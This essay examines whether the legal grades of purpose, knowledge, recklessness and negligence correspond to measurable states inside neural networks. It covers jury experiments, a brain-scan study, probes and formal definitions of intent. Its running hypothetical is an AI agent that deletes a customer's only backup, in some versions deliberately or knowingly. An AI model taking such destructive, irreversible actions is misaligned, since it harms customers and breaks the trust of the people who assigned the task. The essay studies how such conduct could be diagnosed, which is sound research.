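# Purpose, Knowledge, Recklessness and Negligence: Applying the Legal Grades of Guilt to Neural Network Internals

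## What do the four legal grades mean, and what can be measured inside a network?

A conviction for a serious offence depends on both what the person did and their state of mind. Lawyers call the required state of mind mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind". *The Psychology and the Mens Rea of Purpose (and Goals)* (Creim and Burrow, 2025) traces the principle back to English laws of about 1115. Most American discussion now uses the scheme in the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), or MPC. The Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and law professors, adopted this draft statute in 1962 for state legislatures to copy or adapt, and later republished it with explanatory notes. The MPC recognises four grades of guilt, in descending order: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence.

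Neural networks now do things that would raise a question of mens rea if a person did them. Researchers can record everything a network computes while it runs, which nobody can do with a human brain. So one can ask whether the four grades correspond to anything inside a network, and whether an investigator could find it.

Suppose a company tells an AI agent, a language model that can issue commands on a computer, to free disk space on a server. The agent prints an inventory of the disk, deletes the largest folder and reports the space freed. That folder held a customer's only backup, and the customer's data are permanently lost. A careful reader could tell from one line of the inventory that no other copy existed. The log of commands is identical in each of the four versions that follow.

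In the purpose version, the agent's goal is to destroy the customer's data, and the request for disk space only gives it an opportunity. If the backup had been in another folder, the agent would have deleted that one instead. In the knowledge version, the agent's goal is to free space. It has worked out from the inventory that no other copy exists, and it deletes the folder because the folder is the biggest. In the recklessness version, the agent has concluded only that there is a serious chance, perhaps one in three, that this is the last copy. It could settle the question with one more command, but it deletes the folder without running that command. In the negligence version, the agent infers nothing about copies from the line in the inventory, although a competent administrator reading it would have stopped.

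The Code does not literally apply to neural networks, because it defines a "person" as a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or association, and an "act" as a bodily movement. Here the grades name states that might differ inside an agent, without implying that the agent could stand trial. "Aware" means that the information is available to the model for reasoning, report and choice, and does not imply that the model experiences anything.

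### The definitions

Section 2.02(2) of the *Model Penal Code* defines each grade in relation to a material element of an offence. An element can be the conduct itself, its result, or an attendant circumstance, which is a fact that must hold when the person acts, such as that the property belongs to somebody else.

A person acts purposely towards conduct or a result when it is the person's "conscious object" to engage in that conduct or cause that result. For circumstances, it is enough to be aware of them, or to believe or hope that they exist. A person acts knowingly when aware that the conduct is of the relevant nature or that the circumstances exist. For a result, the person must be aware that it is "practically certain" to follow, but need not want it. Under another subsection, which bears on wilful blindness, awareness of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowledge of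 it, unless the person actually believes that it does not exist.

Recklessness means that the person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that the element exists or will result, and that doing so is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in that situation. Negligence means that the person "should be aware" of such a risk but is not, and that this failure is a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take.

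Each boundary between neighbouring grades therefore depends on a different aspect of the person's state of mind. Purpose differs from knowledge in what the person was trying to bring about, knowledge differs from recklessness mainly in how likely the person thought the harm was, and recklessness differs from negligence in whether the person was aware of the risk at all. Terms such as "unjustifiable" and "gross deviation" compare the person with an external standard, which cannot be found by examining the person's mind.

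Because the definitions apply to each element separately, a single act can involve several grades. In the backup case, running the delete command is conduct, the lack of another copy is a circumstance, and the customer's loss is a result. The agent issues the command purposely in all four versions, but that doesn't determine its grade for the loss. If a statute names one grade without saying which elements it governs, section 2.02(4) applies it to all the material ones. If the seriousness of an offence depends on the grade, section 2.02(10) uses the lowest grade that the evidence establishes for any material element. The American Law Institute's explanatory note gives the example of someone who kills purposely, in the negligent belief that only this will save his own life. The Code treats him as a negligent killer.

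Two other rules determine what a prosecutor must prove. If a statute doesn't specify a state of mind, section 2.02(3) requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness. Negligence is enough only where the law says so, so by default guilt requires at least consciously ignoring a risk, not just failing to notice it. Under section 2.02(5), proof of a higher grade also satisfies a requirement for a lower one, so proof of knowledge or purpose is enough for an offence that requires recklessness.

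Under this rule, a higher grade legally includes the lower ones, but the mental states they describe do not always include one another. Someone who fires at an enemy from so far away that a hit is unlikely, and hits, kills purposely without having been practically certain of the result. An agent that tried to destroy the backup by deleting a folder with a one in ten chance of containing it would likewise act with purpose but without knowledge. Purpose and knowledge can each occur without the other, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. The rule still helps investigators, because a tool that cannot tell purpose from knowledge may be good enough when the offence requires only knowledge.

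Strict liability ranks below negligence and has no mental element. The Code calls it absolute liability, and section 2.05 confines it to violations, which are minor offences that carry nothing worse than a fine. If a statute outside the Code imposes it for a more serious offence, the offence is reduced to a violation unless the prosecution proves at least negligence. Creim and Burrow count strict liability as a fifth level, found mostly in rules on pollution, consumer protection and traffic. They add that the act must still be voluntary, so a seizure would excuse the defendant. They also describe *Staples v. United States* (1994), in which the Supreme Court refused to read a federal gun law as strict liability just because Congress had not mentioned a mental state. The defendant had not known that his gun carried an illegal modification.

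If the inventory in the backup case had wrongly listed a second copy, none of the four grades would apply, because a reasonable administrator would have trusted the listing too. A rule that fined every loss of customer data regardless of fault would still penalize whoever is responsible for the agent, and applying it would not require looking inside the network.

### What depends on the grade

The Code has no legal force until a legislature enacts it. England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, counts twenty-five states whose culpability provisions the Code influenced. Creim and Burrow count thirty that use its approach, either in whole or mixed with older common law. Their count is presumably higher because it includes more of the mixed states. New Hampshire's enactment, the General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability*, requires one of the four grades for every murder,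 felony or misdemeanour and none for a violation.

Homicide shows most clearly how much the grade matters, because the death is the same whichever grade applies. Article 210 of the Code makes a purposeful or knowing killing murder, a reckless one manslaughter and a negligent one negligent homicide, and Section 6.06 sets the prison terms. The backup case is closer to property damage, which the Code treats differently. The table compares the two, with the ordinary maximum sentence for each. The right-hand column assumes that a human technician did the damage and that files on a disk are "tangible property", as the Code's offence of criminal mischief requires. The second assumption is doubtful, since the drafters chose that phrase to keep the offence narrow.

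| Grade | Causing a death | Destroying another's property, loss above $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Murder: life | Felony of the third degree: five years |
| Knowledge | Murder: life | Petty misdemeanour: thirty days |
| Recklessness | Manslaughter: ten years (murder, if it shows extreme indifference to human life) | Petty misdemeanour: thirty days |
| Negligence | Negligent homicide: five years | No offence, unless the person used fire, explosives or similar means |

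The law treats a killing the same whether the killer wanted the death or only knew it would happen. For the backup, the same distinction separates five years from thirty days, because the heavier grades in the mischief section apply only to someone who purposely causes the loss, and knowledge counts only as a substitute for recklessness. The boundary between grades that an investigator needs to find therefore depends on the offence.

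One cell in the table has no precise definition. A reckless killing becomes murder if the recklessness shows extreme indifference to human life. The drafters doubted, in commentary quoted by Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, that this test could "be further clarified" and left it to the judge or jury. A measurement inside a brain or a network might show how large a risk the person or network perceived, but not where ordinary recklessness ends and extreme indifference begins.

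### What a network lets an investigator see

A language model is a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic steps that use adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the values of the weights. The network processes text in small pieces called tokens. For every token, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. The last layer produces a probability for each possible next token. The weights and activations together are the network's internals.

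Anyone who runs the model can record all of them. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares this with functional MRI, which typically averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons in each 27-cubic-millimetre cube of brain tissue. Recording an artificial network requires no such averaging. An investigator can also replay the moment of the deletion with the same inputs as often as needed, which no court can do with a defendant. But the recording is a mass of numbers, with no labels to show which of them have to do with backups.

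The most common way to label activations is with a probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from them. Researchers collect many labeled examples, record the model's activations at some layer, fit the classifier on most of the examples and test it on the rest. The simplest kind, the linear probe, computes ŷ = g(W·h + b), where h is the list of activations, W and b are learned in training, and g turns the weighted sum into a prediction. *Understanding Large Language Models* gives the example of Bürger and colleagues, who in 2024 fed a model true and false statements and trained a linear classifier to distinguish them using only the activations. This worked in the early to middle layers. In later layers, the information was either gone or in a form that a linear classifier could no longer separate.

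For the backup case, one would write many inventories, some in which the folder to be deleted is the only copy and some in which it is not, train a linear probe to tell them apart, and apply it to the agent's activations just before the deletion. If the probe finds nothing, the information may still be there in a form that a linear probe misses, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains. A more flexible probe might detect it, but the survey warns that a very flexible one can learn the task by itself and appear to find structure that the network did not have.

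If the probe succeeds, it shows that the information is available in the activations, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a network can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later step reads. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on a model's final layer recovered the right answer on 73.9 per cent of the trials the model had got wrong, about 37 times the rate of chance. A probe that read "only copy" from the agent's activations would therefore fit the version with knowledge, and it might also fit the version with negligence, if the line in the inventory left a trace that no later step used.

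To find out what the network uses, researchers intervene on its activations. They remove, add or replace a representation and check whether the behaviour changes. Interventions can use the directions that probes find, and *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites studies that added such directions back into the activations to steer a model's output. With the agent, one could strengthen the representation of "only copy" and see whether it now stops to ask. If it does, that representation is at least able to guide its choices. However, a strong enough change can put a network into a state that it would never reach on its own, and its behaviour there is weak evidence about the original run.

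Probes require the investigator to know in advance what to look for, and features are an attempt to avoid this requirement. A second network learns, without labels, to express each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. People then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. One feature might respond to backups and another to irreversible actions. The method has not made probes obsolete, and *Why Linear Interpretability Works* reports that such features do not consistently beat simple linear baselines on probing tasks.

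An attribution graph is a diagram that traces, for a single prompt, which features strengthened or weakened which others between the input and the output. Researchers usually draw it from a simplified substitute for the network, because the original is too complex to follow directly. The graph is a hypothesis until interventions on the original network confirm it.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This chain of thought is a different kind of evidence from internals, because it is text the model produces and it can leave things out. It also has some effect on what follows, because the model takes in each written step before producing the next. If an agent wrote "this looks like the last copy, deleting anyway", any court would recognise that as evidence. If its reasoning never mentioned copies, all four versions would remain possible. The two kinds of evidence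 can be checked against each other. For example, *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trains probes on a model's activations at the end of each written step to read off information such as the final true-or-false answer to a logic problem while the reasoning is still under way.

Most attempts to apply mens rea to AI look at neither. *Operational Agency* (2026) treats the objective that engineers set for a system as a proxy for intent and uses it to infer the developer's or deployer's state of mind. Under this approach, an instruction to maximise user engagement at all costs might suggest recklessness or negligence. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) judges an agent by its behaviour. Because it does not model the agent's beliefs, it claims only to find evidence of intent. Courts have likewise long inferred people's states of mind from observable evidence.

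The internals could add something to that, or they could be ambiguous exactly where the law distinguishes between grades. Suppose an investigator has the complete activations from the moment of the deletion, the agent's written reasoning, and the ability to alter the network and rerun it. Could the investigator tell which of the four versions took place? If only some of them can be told apart, which ones?

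## Are the grades distinct states in the human mind?

Searching a network for the four grades makes sense only if they are distinct states, and the Code's drafters never established that they are, even in people. Herbert Wechsler, the law professor who led the drafting, preferred ordinary language to technical psychology and doubted that science had much to offer criminal law. Kuersten and Medaglia (2021) note in *Neuroscience and the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Categories* that the drafters cited no psychological research in their comments on the four grades.

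The boundary between knowing that a result will follow and merely risking it is also fairly recent. Lawyers have long asked whether a defendant knew a fact, such as that goods were stolen, but knowledge of a future result, as a grade between wanting the harm and risking it, seems to be an American invention. *Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) traces its first suggestion to a treatise of the 1830s and gives the example of a hunter who kills a man while shooting at a bird. He is reckless if he shoots over the man's head, and he acts knowingly if he shoots through the man to hit the bird. In both cases he consciously ignores a known risk, and only the size of the risk differs. The line between the two grades might therefore be a point that lawyers chose on a continuous scale of probability, with no corresponding change in the mind.

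The scheme works as the drafters intended only if people's minds differ in these ways and jurors can recognise the differences. Researchers have tested the second condition far more often than the first.

### How well people sort the grades

Shen and colleagues wrote 150 short scenarios in which somebody causes harm, most with a sentence revealing the person's state of mind. For recklessness, that sentence mentioned awareness of a substantial risk. Participants were good at recognising purposeful, negligent and blameless conduct, but not at telling knowing from reckless conduct. According to Kuersten and Medaglia, they correctly labelled about 50 per cent of the knowing cases and 40 per cent of the reckless ones. Guessing among the five labels would have given 20 per cent. When setting punishments, participants mostly treated the two grades alike, and often punished the reckless person more.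 Shen and colleagues suggested clearer jury instructions, new definitions, or dropping the distinction, perhaps only for homicide.

Part of the difficulty came from the wording. In *The Language of Mens Rea*, Ginther, Shen and colleagues (2014) rewrote the definitions and the sentences about state of mind, and participants recognised recklessness more often, but knowing and reckless remained the hardest grades to classify. With the best wording, 59 per cent of participants identified reckless scenarios correctly, and in 70 per cent of the errors participants classified them as knowing.

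Those scenarios concerned results, usually whether somebody would be hurt or killed. *Decoding Guilty Minds* (Ginther, Shen and colleagues, 2018) reports six later experiments on circumstances, such as whether a briefcase contains drugs. Disputes about state of mind concern circumstances more often, because many statutes punish only those who knew the relevant fact. Someone who transports hazardous waste without a permit, for example, generally commits no crime unless he knows that the waste is hazardous. The researchers also removed the sentence that revealed the state of mind, so participants had to infer it from the story.

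Participants now recognised knowledge 81 per cent of the time, recklessness 40 per cent and negligence 53 per cent, by Kuersten and Medaglia's account. More descriptive scenarios changed the figures to 76, 58 and 63. Some errors were reasonable, since the recklessness and negligence scenarios allowed more than one answer. Ginther and colleagues concluded that ordinary people can apply the Code's scheme largely as its drafters assumed. However, their participants thought recklessness was enough for punishment, and many still thought so after reading that the statute required knowledge.

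Judgments of a defendant's state of mind also shift with things that have no bearing on it. Mott and Solomon report in *Contrasting Guilty Minds* that mock jurors were less likely to say that someone caused harm "knowingly" if they could say "recklessly" instead. Kuersten and Medaglia describe a study by Robert Beattey and Mark Fondacaro in which more than 60 per cent of participants found purpose where the facts did not support it, and made this mistake more often when the harm was worse.

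A recent preprint, *Modeling guilty minds*, gives the best evidence that people treat knowledge as more than a high degree of risk. In its experiment, 212 participants read stories about smuggling that varied in six respects, including the type of contraband and whether anyone offered payment. They called the protagonist blameless, negligent, reckless or knowing, and rated how risky the situation was. If the grades were steps on one scale of risk, a given increase in perceived risk should raise the odds of crossing each step by the same factor. But perceived risk mattered much less at the step into knowledge than at the lower steps, and participants who chose "knowing" gave lower risk ratings than those who chose "reckless". One possible reason is that a reader who is sure the bag contains drugs no longer thinks of it as a risk. Participants could not choose purpose as an answer, so the experiment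 did not test the boundary between purpose and knowledge.

All these experiments measure what observers think about someone else's state of mind. Observers might miss a real difference between two minds, or agree on one that does not exist. To find out whether the difference exists, researchers have to study the person who acts.

### A brain scan of knowing and risking

Vilares, Wesley and colleagues (2017) were the first to try this with a brain scanner, in *Predicting the knowledge–recklessness distinction in the human brain*. They had forty people play a smuggling game in an fMRI scanner. In each round, a player saw between one and five suitcases, exactly one of which held "valuable content", and decided whether to carry one, chosen at random by the computer, through a checkpoint. A player who saw one suitcase could be certain of carrying the content, while a player who saw five had a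 one in five chance. The researchers counted rounds with one suitcase as knowledge and rounds with more than one as recklessness.

Players also saw ten tunnels, with guards in none, two, four, six or eight of them, which showed the chance of a search. *Detecting Mens Rea in the Brain* (Jones, Montague and Yaffe, 2020) describes the payments. Each round began with $6,000 of play money. Getting contraband through added $2,000, and getting caught with it cost $4,000. Carrying an empty suitcase cost $500, and refusing to carry cost $1,500. At the end, players received one per cent of their balance from one randomly chosen round, between $20 and $80. They played 125 rounds and never learned the outcome of any round.

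Half the players always saw the guards before the suitcases, and half saw the suitcases first. Using only rounds where the player went on to carry a suitcase, the researchers trained a classifier to tell the one-suitcase rounds from the others by the player's brain activity when the suitcases appeared.

Like a linear probe, the classifier computed a weighted sum of many measurements. A scan yields far more measurements than there are examples to learn from, so ordinary regression would fit the noise. Elastic-net regression, the method used here, chooses the weights β by minimising

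prediction error + λ[α Σ|βⱼ| + (1 − α) Σβⱼ²]

where each βⱼ is the weight on one small block of brain tissue, λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights, and α sets the balance between its two parts. The first part pushes most weights to zero, and the second lets blocks with similar activity share the weight. Vilares and colleagues fitted the model on four fifths of the data, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until they had 200 test results.

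They report the share of correct classifications and the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen example of one kind above a randomly chosen example of the other. Perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Each row of the table compares certainty with one level of risk.

| Certainty compared with a risk of | Guards shown first: AUC | Correct | Suitcases shown first: AUC | Correct |
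|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.678 | 55.3% | 0.259 | 32.2% |
| 1 in 3 | 0.924 | 79.6% | 0.380 | 35.3% |
| 1 in 4 | 0.820 | 75.7% | 0.349 | 34.2% |
| 1 in 5 | 0.789 | 71% | 0.287 | 32.1% |

For players who saw the guards first, the classifier separated certainty from a one in five risk much better than chance. Only one in 200 runs with shuffled labels did as well. The classifier also separated certainty from risks of one in three and one in four, but not reliably from a risk of one in two. Vilares and colleagues suggest that the boundary may be a continuum that blurs as risk approaches certainty. The results at lower risks fit that idea less well, because the classifier did better at one in three than at one in five, although the differences may be noise in a group of only twenty players.

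The gap between probabilities of one half and one matters more for the law. Awareness of a high probability can count as knowledge of a fact, so the hard case for a jury is a defendant who thought it 90 per cent likely that the bag held drugs. Nobody in this game faced such odds.

### Why the order of information mattered

The method failed for the twenty players who saw the suitcases first. The classifier scored near 0.3, well below the 0.5 or so expected from a classifier without any information, though Vilares and colleagues describe the result as no better than chance. The patterns it learned from one part of the data tended to predict the wrong label in the rest. In the one in five comparison, every run with shuffled labels scored at least as high as the run with the real ones.

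Both groups saw the same pictures of suitcases, so the pictures alone can't explain the success in the first group. Vilares and colleagues think that players may wait until they have all the information before working out the risks. Players who have already seen the guards can decide as soon as the suitcases appear, but the others must wait to see the guards. The order also affected choices. When six of the ten tunnels had guards, players who had seen the guards first carried a suitcase 40 per cent of the time, against 59 per cent in the other group.

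Kuersten and Medaglia conclude from the same facts that if the classifier works only when the player can already decide, it may be detecting the decision. A player who sees one suitcase knows what is in it whether or not he has seen the guards, so a classifier that detected knowledge should work in both cases. The payments make their explanation more plausible. With no guards, carrying the only suitcase earned a certain $2,000, while carrying one of five earned nothing on average. With guards in eight tunnels, refusing was the better bet for a player with one suitcase and carrying was the better bet for a player with five. Players who were certain of the contents therefore also faced different stakes and a different decision from those who weren't. Vilares and colleagues checked for some of this. They found the same brain areas in rounds without guards, and the result held after they removed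 the effects of the chance of being caught. These checks weaken the objection but don't explain why the method failed in half of the players.

The players who saw the guards first were also six years older on average than the others, so order was not the only difference between the groups.

### What the scans can support

Jones, Montague and Yaffe, who co-wrote the brain study, built a legal argument on it. Some legal scholars suspect that judges and juries choose the label "knowing" or "reckless" according to how severely they want to punish. Jones and colleagues reply that the two labels correspond to a detectable difference in the brain, which weakens the case for abolishing the distinction. They conclude that jurors need better help in applying it. In the abstract of *Detecting Mens Rea in the Brain*, they go further and say that the Code's moral legitimacy depends on whether its categories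 correspond to different brain states.

They also contrast the classifier's 71 per cent with the near coin-flip performance of ordinary people. The comparison is uneven because the classifier chose between two answers, while participants in the sorting experiments chose among five. The classifier also had the easier task of telling certainty from a one in five risk, and the 71 per cent comes from the group in which it worked.

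On the order effect, Jones and colleagues think it more likely that a difference exists in both groups and the scanner missed it in one. They also suggest the distinction may be less meaningful for people who don't realise that they could be caught or that their conduct is illegal. A failed classification in twenty people is weak evidence for this, and the researchers don't recommend any reform.

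Kuersten and Medaglia deny that the experiment elicited recklessness. They argue that only a tribunal, judging afterwards, can decide whether a risk was unjustifiable and ignoring it a gross deviation. In the game, players risked play money in a task the experimenters had asked them to do, and the instructions avoided the word "contraband" so as not to put off people who dislike breaking the law. At most, the experiment produced certainty in some rounds and uncertainty in others. This objection seems right, and Vilares and colleagues largely accept it, writing that both legal states probably involve more than certainty and uncertainty. But it weakens the experiment only to a limited extent, because the difference in perceived probability is the part of the legal boundary that a scan could plausibly detect.

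Kuersten and Medaglia's doubt about whether players were even certain is weaker. They take the poor result for one suitcase against two as a sign that players misjudged the odds. But the difference between one suitcase and two is easy to see, and a noisy measurement explains the result at least as well. Still, the researchers never asked players what they believed, and could have settled the matter by doing so after some of the rounds.

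The timing of the measurement is also a problem. The Code's grades concern the person's state of mind during the conduct, but the classifier used brain activity from the moment the suitcases appeared. At that point, players in the group that saw the suitcases first had not yet seen the guards or made a decision. Vilares and colleagues acknowledge that real cases would be harder still, because people do not commit crimes inside scanners and nobody knows whether a later scan could recover an earlier state of mind. They call it absurd to think that classifying brain data could replace a jury's assessment.

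The most basic disagreement is whether brain data can validate a legal category. Jones and colleagues reason that any psychological difference must involve a difference in the brain, so a legal distinction with no corresponding brain difference would be a fiction. Kuersten and Medaglia answer that the Code defines its grades in psychological terms, and that only what people say and do can show whether such a state exists. They argue that brain data add nothing to the case for the category when they agree with that evidence, and that a conflict is more likely due to an error in the scan or its interpretation.

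Kuersten and Medaglia have the stronger argument about the order of proof. If every psychological difference has a counterpart in the brain, the difference between a one in five risk and a one in two risk has one too, and finding it would give no reason to split recklessness into two crimes. A legislature can't use a difference in the brain to decide where to draw a line. But they concede that once behavioural research has firmly established a state and linked it to a pattern of brain activity, the pattern could serve as evidence of that state elsewhere. That would be useful when behaviour is ambiguous.

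The experiment tested only the boundary between knowledge and recklessness, and only one kind of element, a fact about a suitcase. Vilares and colleagues left purpose and negligence to future studies, and Jones and colleagues say they do not know whether the result extends to harms that an act will cause later. In the backup case, the result would apply to the missing second copy, not to the customer's loss.

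### Labels for a network

The brain classifier could be no better than its labels, as Vilares and colleagues acknowledge. They labeled a round as knowing because they assumed, as a matter of common sense, that a person who picks up the only suitcase knows what it holds. The label did not come from a scan. Anyone who trains a probe on an agent's activations will face the same problem. If the labels on the disk inventories record only whether the folder is the last copy, they describe the input, which is the same in the knowledge and negligence versions of the backup case.

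Kuersten and Medaglia recommend that researchers first find a reliable way to produce and measure the state, then settle how it maps onto the Code's terms, and only then look for its physical trace. The same order would suit networks. For the agent, that could mean asking it how many copies exist, offering it a choice whose best option depends on the number, and checking whether it warns the customer when a warning has no downside. If the results agree, the example can be labeled "knowledge". People who label an agent's logs by reading them should not see how much damage followed, because the severity of harm strongly affected Beattey and Fondacaro's participants.

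In the suitcase game, the number of suitcases changed the picture on the screen and the money at stake along with the probability. The inventories should therefore vary in length, wording and stakes independently of whether another copy exists, and some test inventories should present the information in an order absent from the probe's training data. Order is especially important because a language model reads from left to right. If the inventory comes before the request to free space, the activations at the inventory line cannot reflect that request, whereas those at the delete command can reflect both the inventory and the request.

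Researchers can run the same network through both orders from the same starting point, whereas Vilares and colleagues compared two different groups of people. Researchers can also intervene on the representation that the probe found, while the scanner study could show only a correlation between brain activity and the suitcases. But intervening does not correct a bad label. If the probe has learned to detect the word "only", strengthening that signal might make the agent more cautious without showing that it knew anything about the backup in the original run.

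## What would each grade have to be inside a network?

Labeling an agent's activations "knowledge" or "purpose" requires a criterion for when each label is correct. The Code defines these terms by a person's awareness and conscious objects. For a network, the definitions become three questions. Does the network represent the harm, and how likely does it represent the harm to be? Does that representation make the network more or less likely to choose the act? Does the conduct fall short of an external standard?

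Let p be the probability that the network assigns to the harm, and w the weight of the harm in its choice. The weight is positive if the prospect of harm makes the act more attractive, negative if less attractive, and zero if it makes no difference. The third question has no number because a court has to answer it.

### The backup case in numbers

Suppose the agent can delete the folder or compress it. Deleting scores 10 for the space it frees, while compressing scores 8 and destroys nothing. The customer's possible loss adds w × p to the score for deleting, and the agent takes the option with the higher total.

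In the purpose version, deleting is worth only 7 for space, perhaps because the agent would have to rebuild an index afterwards, so an agent interested only in space would compress instead. The table adds a fifth version, the long shot, in which the agent wants the loss but is far from sure of causing it.

| Version | Score for space | p | w | Total for deleting | Total if the loss drops out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
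| Purpose | 7 | 0.99 | +2 | 8.98 | 7 |
| Long shot | 7 | 0.6 | +2 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Knowledge | 10 | 0.99 | −1 | 9.01 | 10 |
| Recklessness | 10 | 0.3 | −1 | 9.7 | 10 |
| Negligence | 10 | none | none | 10 | 10 |

Every total for deleting is above 8, so all five agents delete the folder. Without the loss in the sum, the agents in the top two rows switch to compressing and the others still delete the folder.

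The agent in the long shot has purpose without knowledge, so the grades cannot be steps on one scale. Ordering the agents by p would put the long-shot agent below the one that merely knows. Ordering them by w would give the knowing and reckless agents the same rank, although the law separates them. A probe that measured p perfectly could tell knowledge from recklessness, but it would read 0.99 for both knowledge and purpose.

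The reckless agent skips the command that checks for another copy because the result could not change its choice. Even if the check had confirmed that this was the last copy, deleting would have scored 9 and still won. With a weight of −3, checking would have been worthwhile, because a confirmed last copy would have lowered the score for deleting to 7.

Knowledge does not depend on w. An agent that gives the loss a probability of 0.99 and a weight of zero knows as much as one that counts the loss against deleting. Strengthening the representation of "only copy" and watching whether the agent stops can therefore miss knowledge. The indifferent agent would not stop, and its representation would look like a leftover trace that no later step uses. To distinguish its knowledge from such a trace, an investigator would need to find another use of the same information, such as the agent's answer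 when asked how many copies exist.

An agent can be negligent even if it represents the possible loss. It might give the loss a probability of 0.01 when a competent administrator reading the same inventory would have given it 0.99. The agent would then be unaware of a substantial risk. Whether 0.01 was a culpable misreading or a fair estimate depends on the inventory and the outside standard.

### Formal definitions of intent

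Computer scientists have expressed the test in the table's last column mathematically. Much of the later work builds on *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). The paper's definition requires the agent to have a probability for each way the world might be and a utility function, which scores each complete outcome by how good the agent considers it. A causal model describes the world through variables, such as "folder deleted", "space freed" and "data lost", and equations for how some variables affect others.

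An agent that performs action a intends to affect a set of variables O if

E[u(a)] ≤ max E[u(a′, with O set to the values that a would have produced)]

and no smaller set satisfies the inequality. Here E[u] is expected utility, and the maximum runs over the alternative actions a′. If the outcome were going to happen anyway, and some other action would then be at least as good, the outcome was the agent's reason for acting.

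In the purpose version, giving compression the same prospect of loss raises its score from 8 to 9.98, which beats the 8.98 of the option the agent chose, so the agent intends the loss. In the knowledge version, the same change lowers compression's score to 7.01, below the chosen option's 9.01, so the agent doesn't intend the loss. It does intend to free the space, because compression would score 10 and win if it freed as much. With a simple sum like this, adding the loss to both options has the same effect on the choice as removing it from both.

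The definition uses sets of variables because agents can have more than one motive. In one of Halpern's examples, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella will have lunch. If he gains 100 units of utility from Rufus's death and nothing from Sibella's, he intends only Rufus's death. If he gains 50 from each, he would still plant the bomb if it could kill only one of them. Testing the deaths one at a time would therefore imply, absurdly, that he intends neither. He loses his reason to plant the bomb only when both outcomes are fixed regardless of what he does.

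An agent that wants the loss and gets the usual 10 for space scores 11.98 by deleting. Without the loss, it would still delete, because deleting would score 10 and compressing 8. Granting compression the space raises its score only to 10, and granting it the loss raises it only to 9.98. Compression matches deletion only when granted both, so under Halpern's definition the agent intends both. An investigator who erased the network's representation of the loss and saw the agent delete the folder anyway would therefore not have ruled out purpose. The Code's wording doesn't settle whether such a welcome bonus is a "conscious object".

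To decide which outcome an agent intends, Halpern adds that it must be the best one the agent considers possible. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, show that this gives wrong answers. Suppose a system recommends videos to maximise watch time, and a user sometimes falls asleep with the app running. Sleep is the best outcome for the system, but the system cannot influence it. Under the 2018 definition, the system intends the watch time it gets when the user is asleep, but not the watch time it gets when its own choice of video keeps the user watching. Ward and colleagues instead tie each intended outcome to the settings, meaning the ways chance might turn out, in which the agent's choice makes the difference. They prove that, under this definition, an agent can intend only outcomes that its decision causes in its own model of the world. In the long-shot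 version, the agent intends the loss only in the settings where the folder is the only copy.

Halpern is uneasy about calling unlikely outcomes intended, for a different reason. He thinks it strange to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win, and prefers "hopes". The law does count aiming at an unlikely outcome as purpose, and the legal view is the one that matters for the backup case.

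Both definitions capture purpose and leave out knowledge. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, illustrates the gap with a man who puts a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance. Under the 2018 definition he intends the explosion and the payout, but not the deaths of the passengers. English law calls his attitude to the deaths oblique intent, which is close to the Code's knowledge and can be enough for murder. Ashton's definition counts a side effect as obliquely intended if either of two probabilities exceeds a threshold C:

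P(side effect | act) > C, or P(side effect | act and intended result) > C

The second condition covers an unreliable bomb that has a 1.5 per cent chance of exploding. The deaths are unlikely, but certain if the bomber gets what he wants. The Code's definition of a knowing result, taken literally, contains only the first condition. Suppose the delete command in the knowledge version works only one time in ten. The probability of loss is then 0.099 when the agent issues the command, but 0.99 if the command frees the space. An investigator would have to decide which probability to look for, and a probe trained on one might miss the other.

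Knowledge is easier to establish than purpose because oblique intent requires no utility function, so p is enough and w can remain unknown. However, the threshold C is a free choice, and neither the Code nor Ashton gives a figure for it.

A companion paper, *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021), starts from case law and proposes a definition of direct intent, the English counterpart of purpose. The agent must have had alternatives, been able to observe or infer the result, and foreseen that the action could cause it. It must also have aimed at the result, but Ashton treats the aim as implicit if the agent had another option that it expected to be less likely to cause the result. Compression was such an option, so on a literal reading both the knowing agent and the reckless agent directly intended the loss. Ashton defends this shortcut as a reflection of what courts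 do because they cannot look inside a defendant's head. They can look inside a network, and a definition that merges purpose, knowledge and recklessness would make no use of that.

All these definitions also depend on which variables the modeller includes. In Halpern's version of the trolley problem, an agent diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where hitting one man will stop it before it kills five others. The agent intends the collision but not the man's death if the model has separate variables for them, and intends the death if one variable covers both. Similarly, in the knowledge version of the backup case, the agent would intend the data loss as its way of freeing space if a single variable covered "folder gone" and "customer's data lost". Halpern accepts that intent is relative to a model and thinks a single variable is appropriate if the agent cannot imagine one event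 without the other. For a network, that is partly a question about internals, since an investigator could test whether the two events have representations that vary independently.

### Inferring intent from behaviour

Utility functions and private causal models are hard to observe, so Ward and colleagues also offer a definition that needs neither. An agent behaviourally intends an outcome if it changes its policy when someone fixes that outcome in advance. They prove that this definition matches the one based on beliefs and utility if the agent chooses the best policy under every possible change to its environment and prefers one policy to another only when the first is strictly better.

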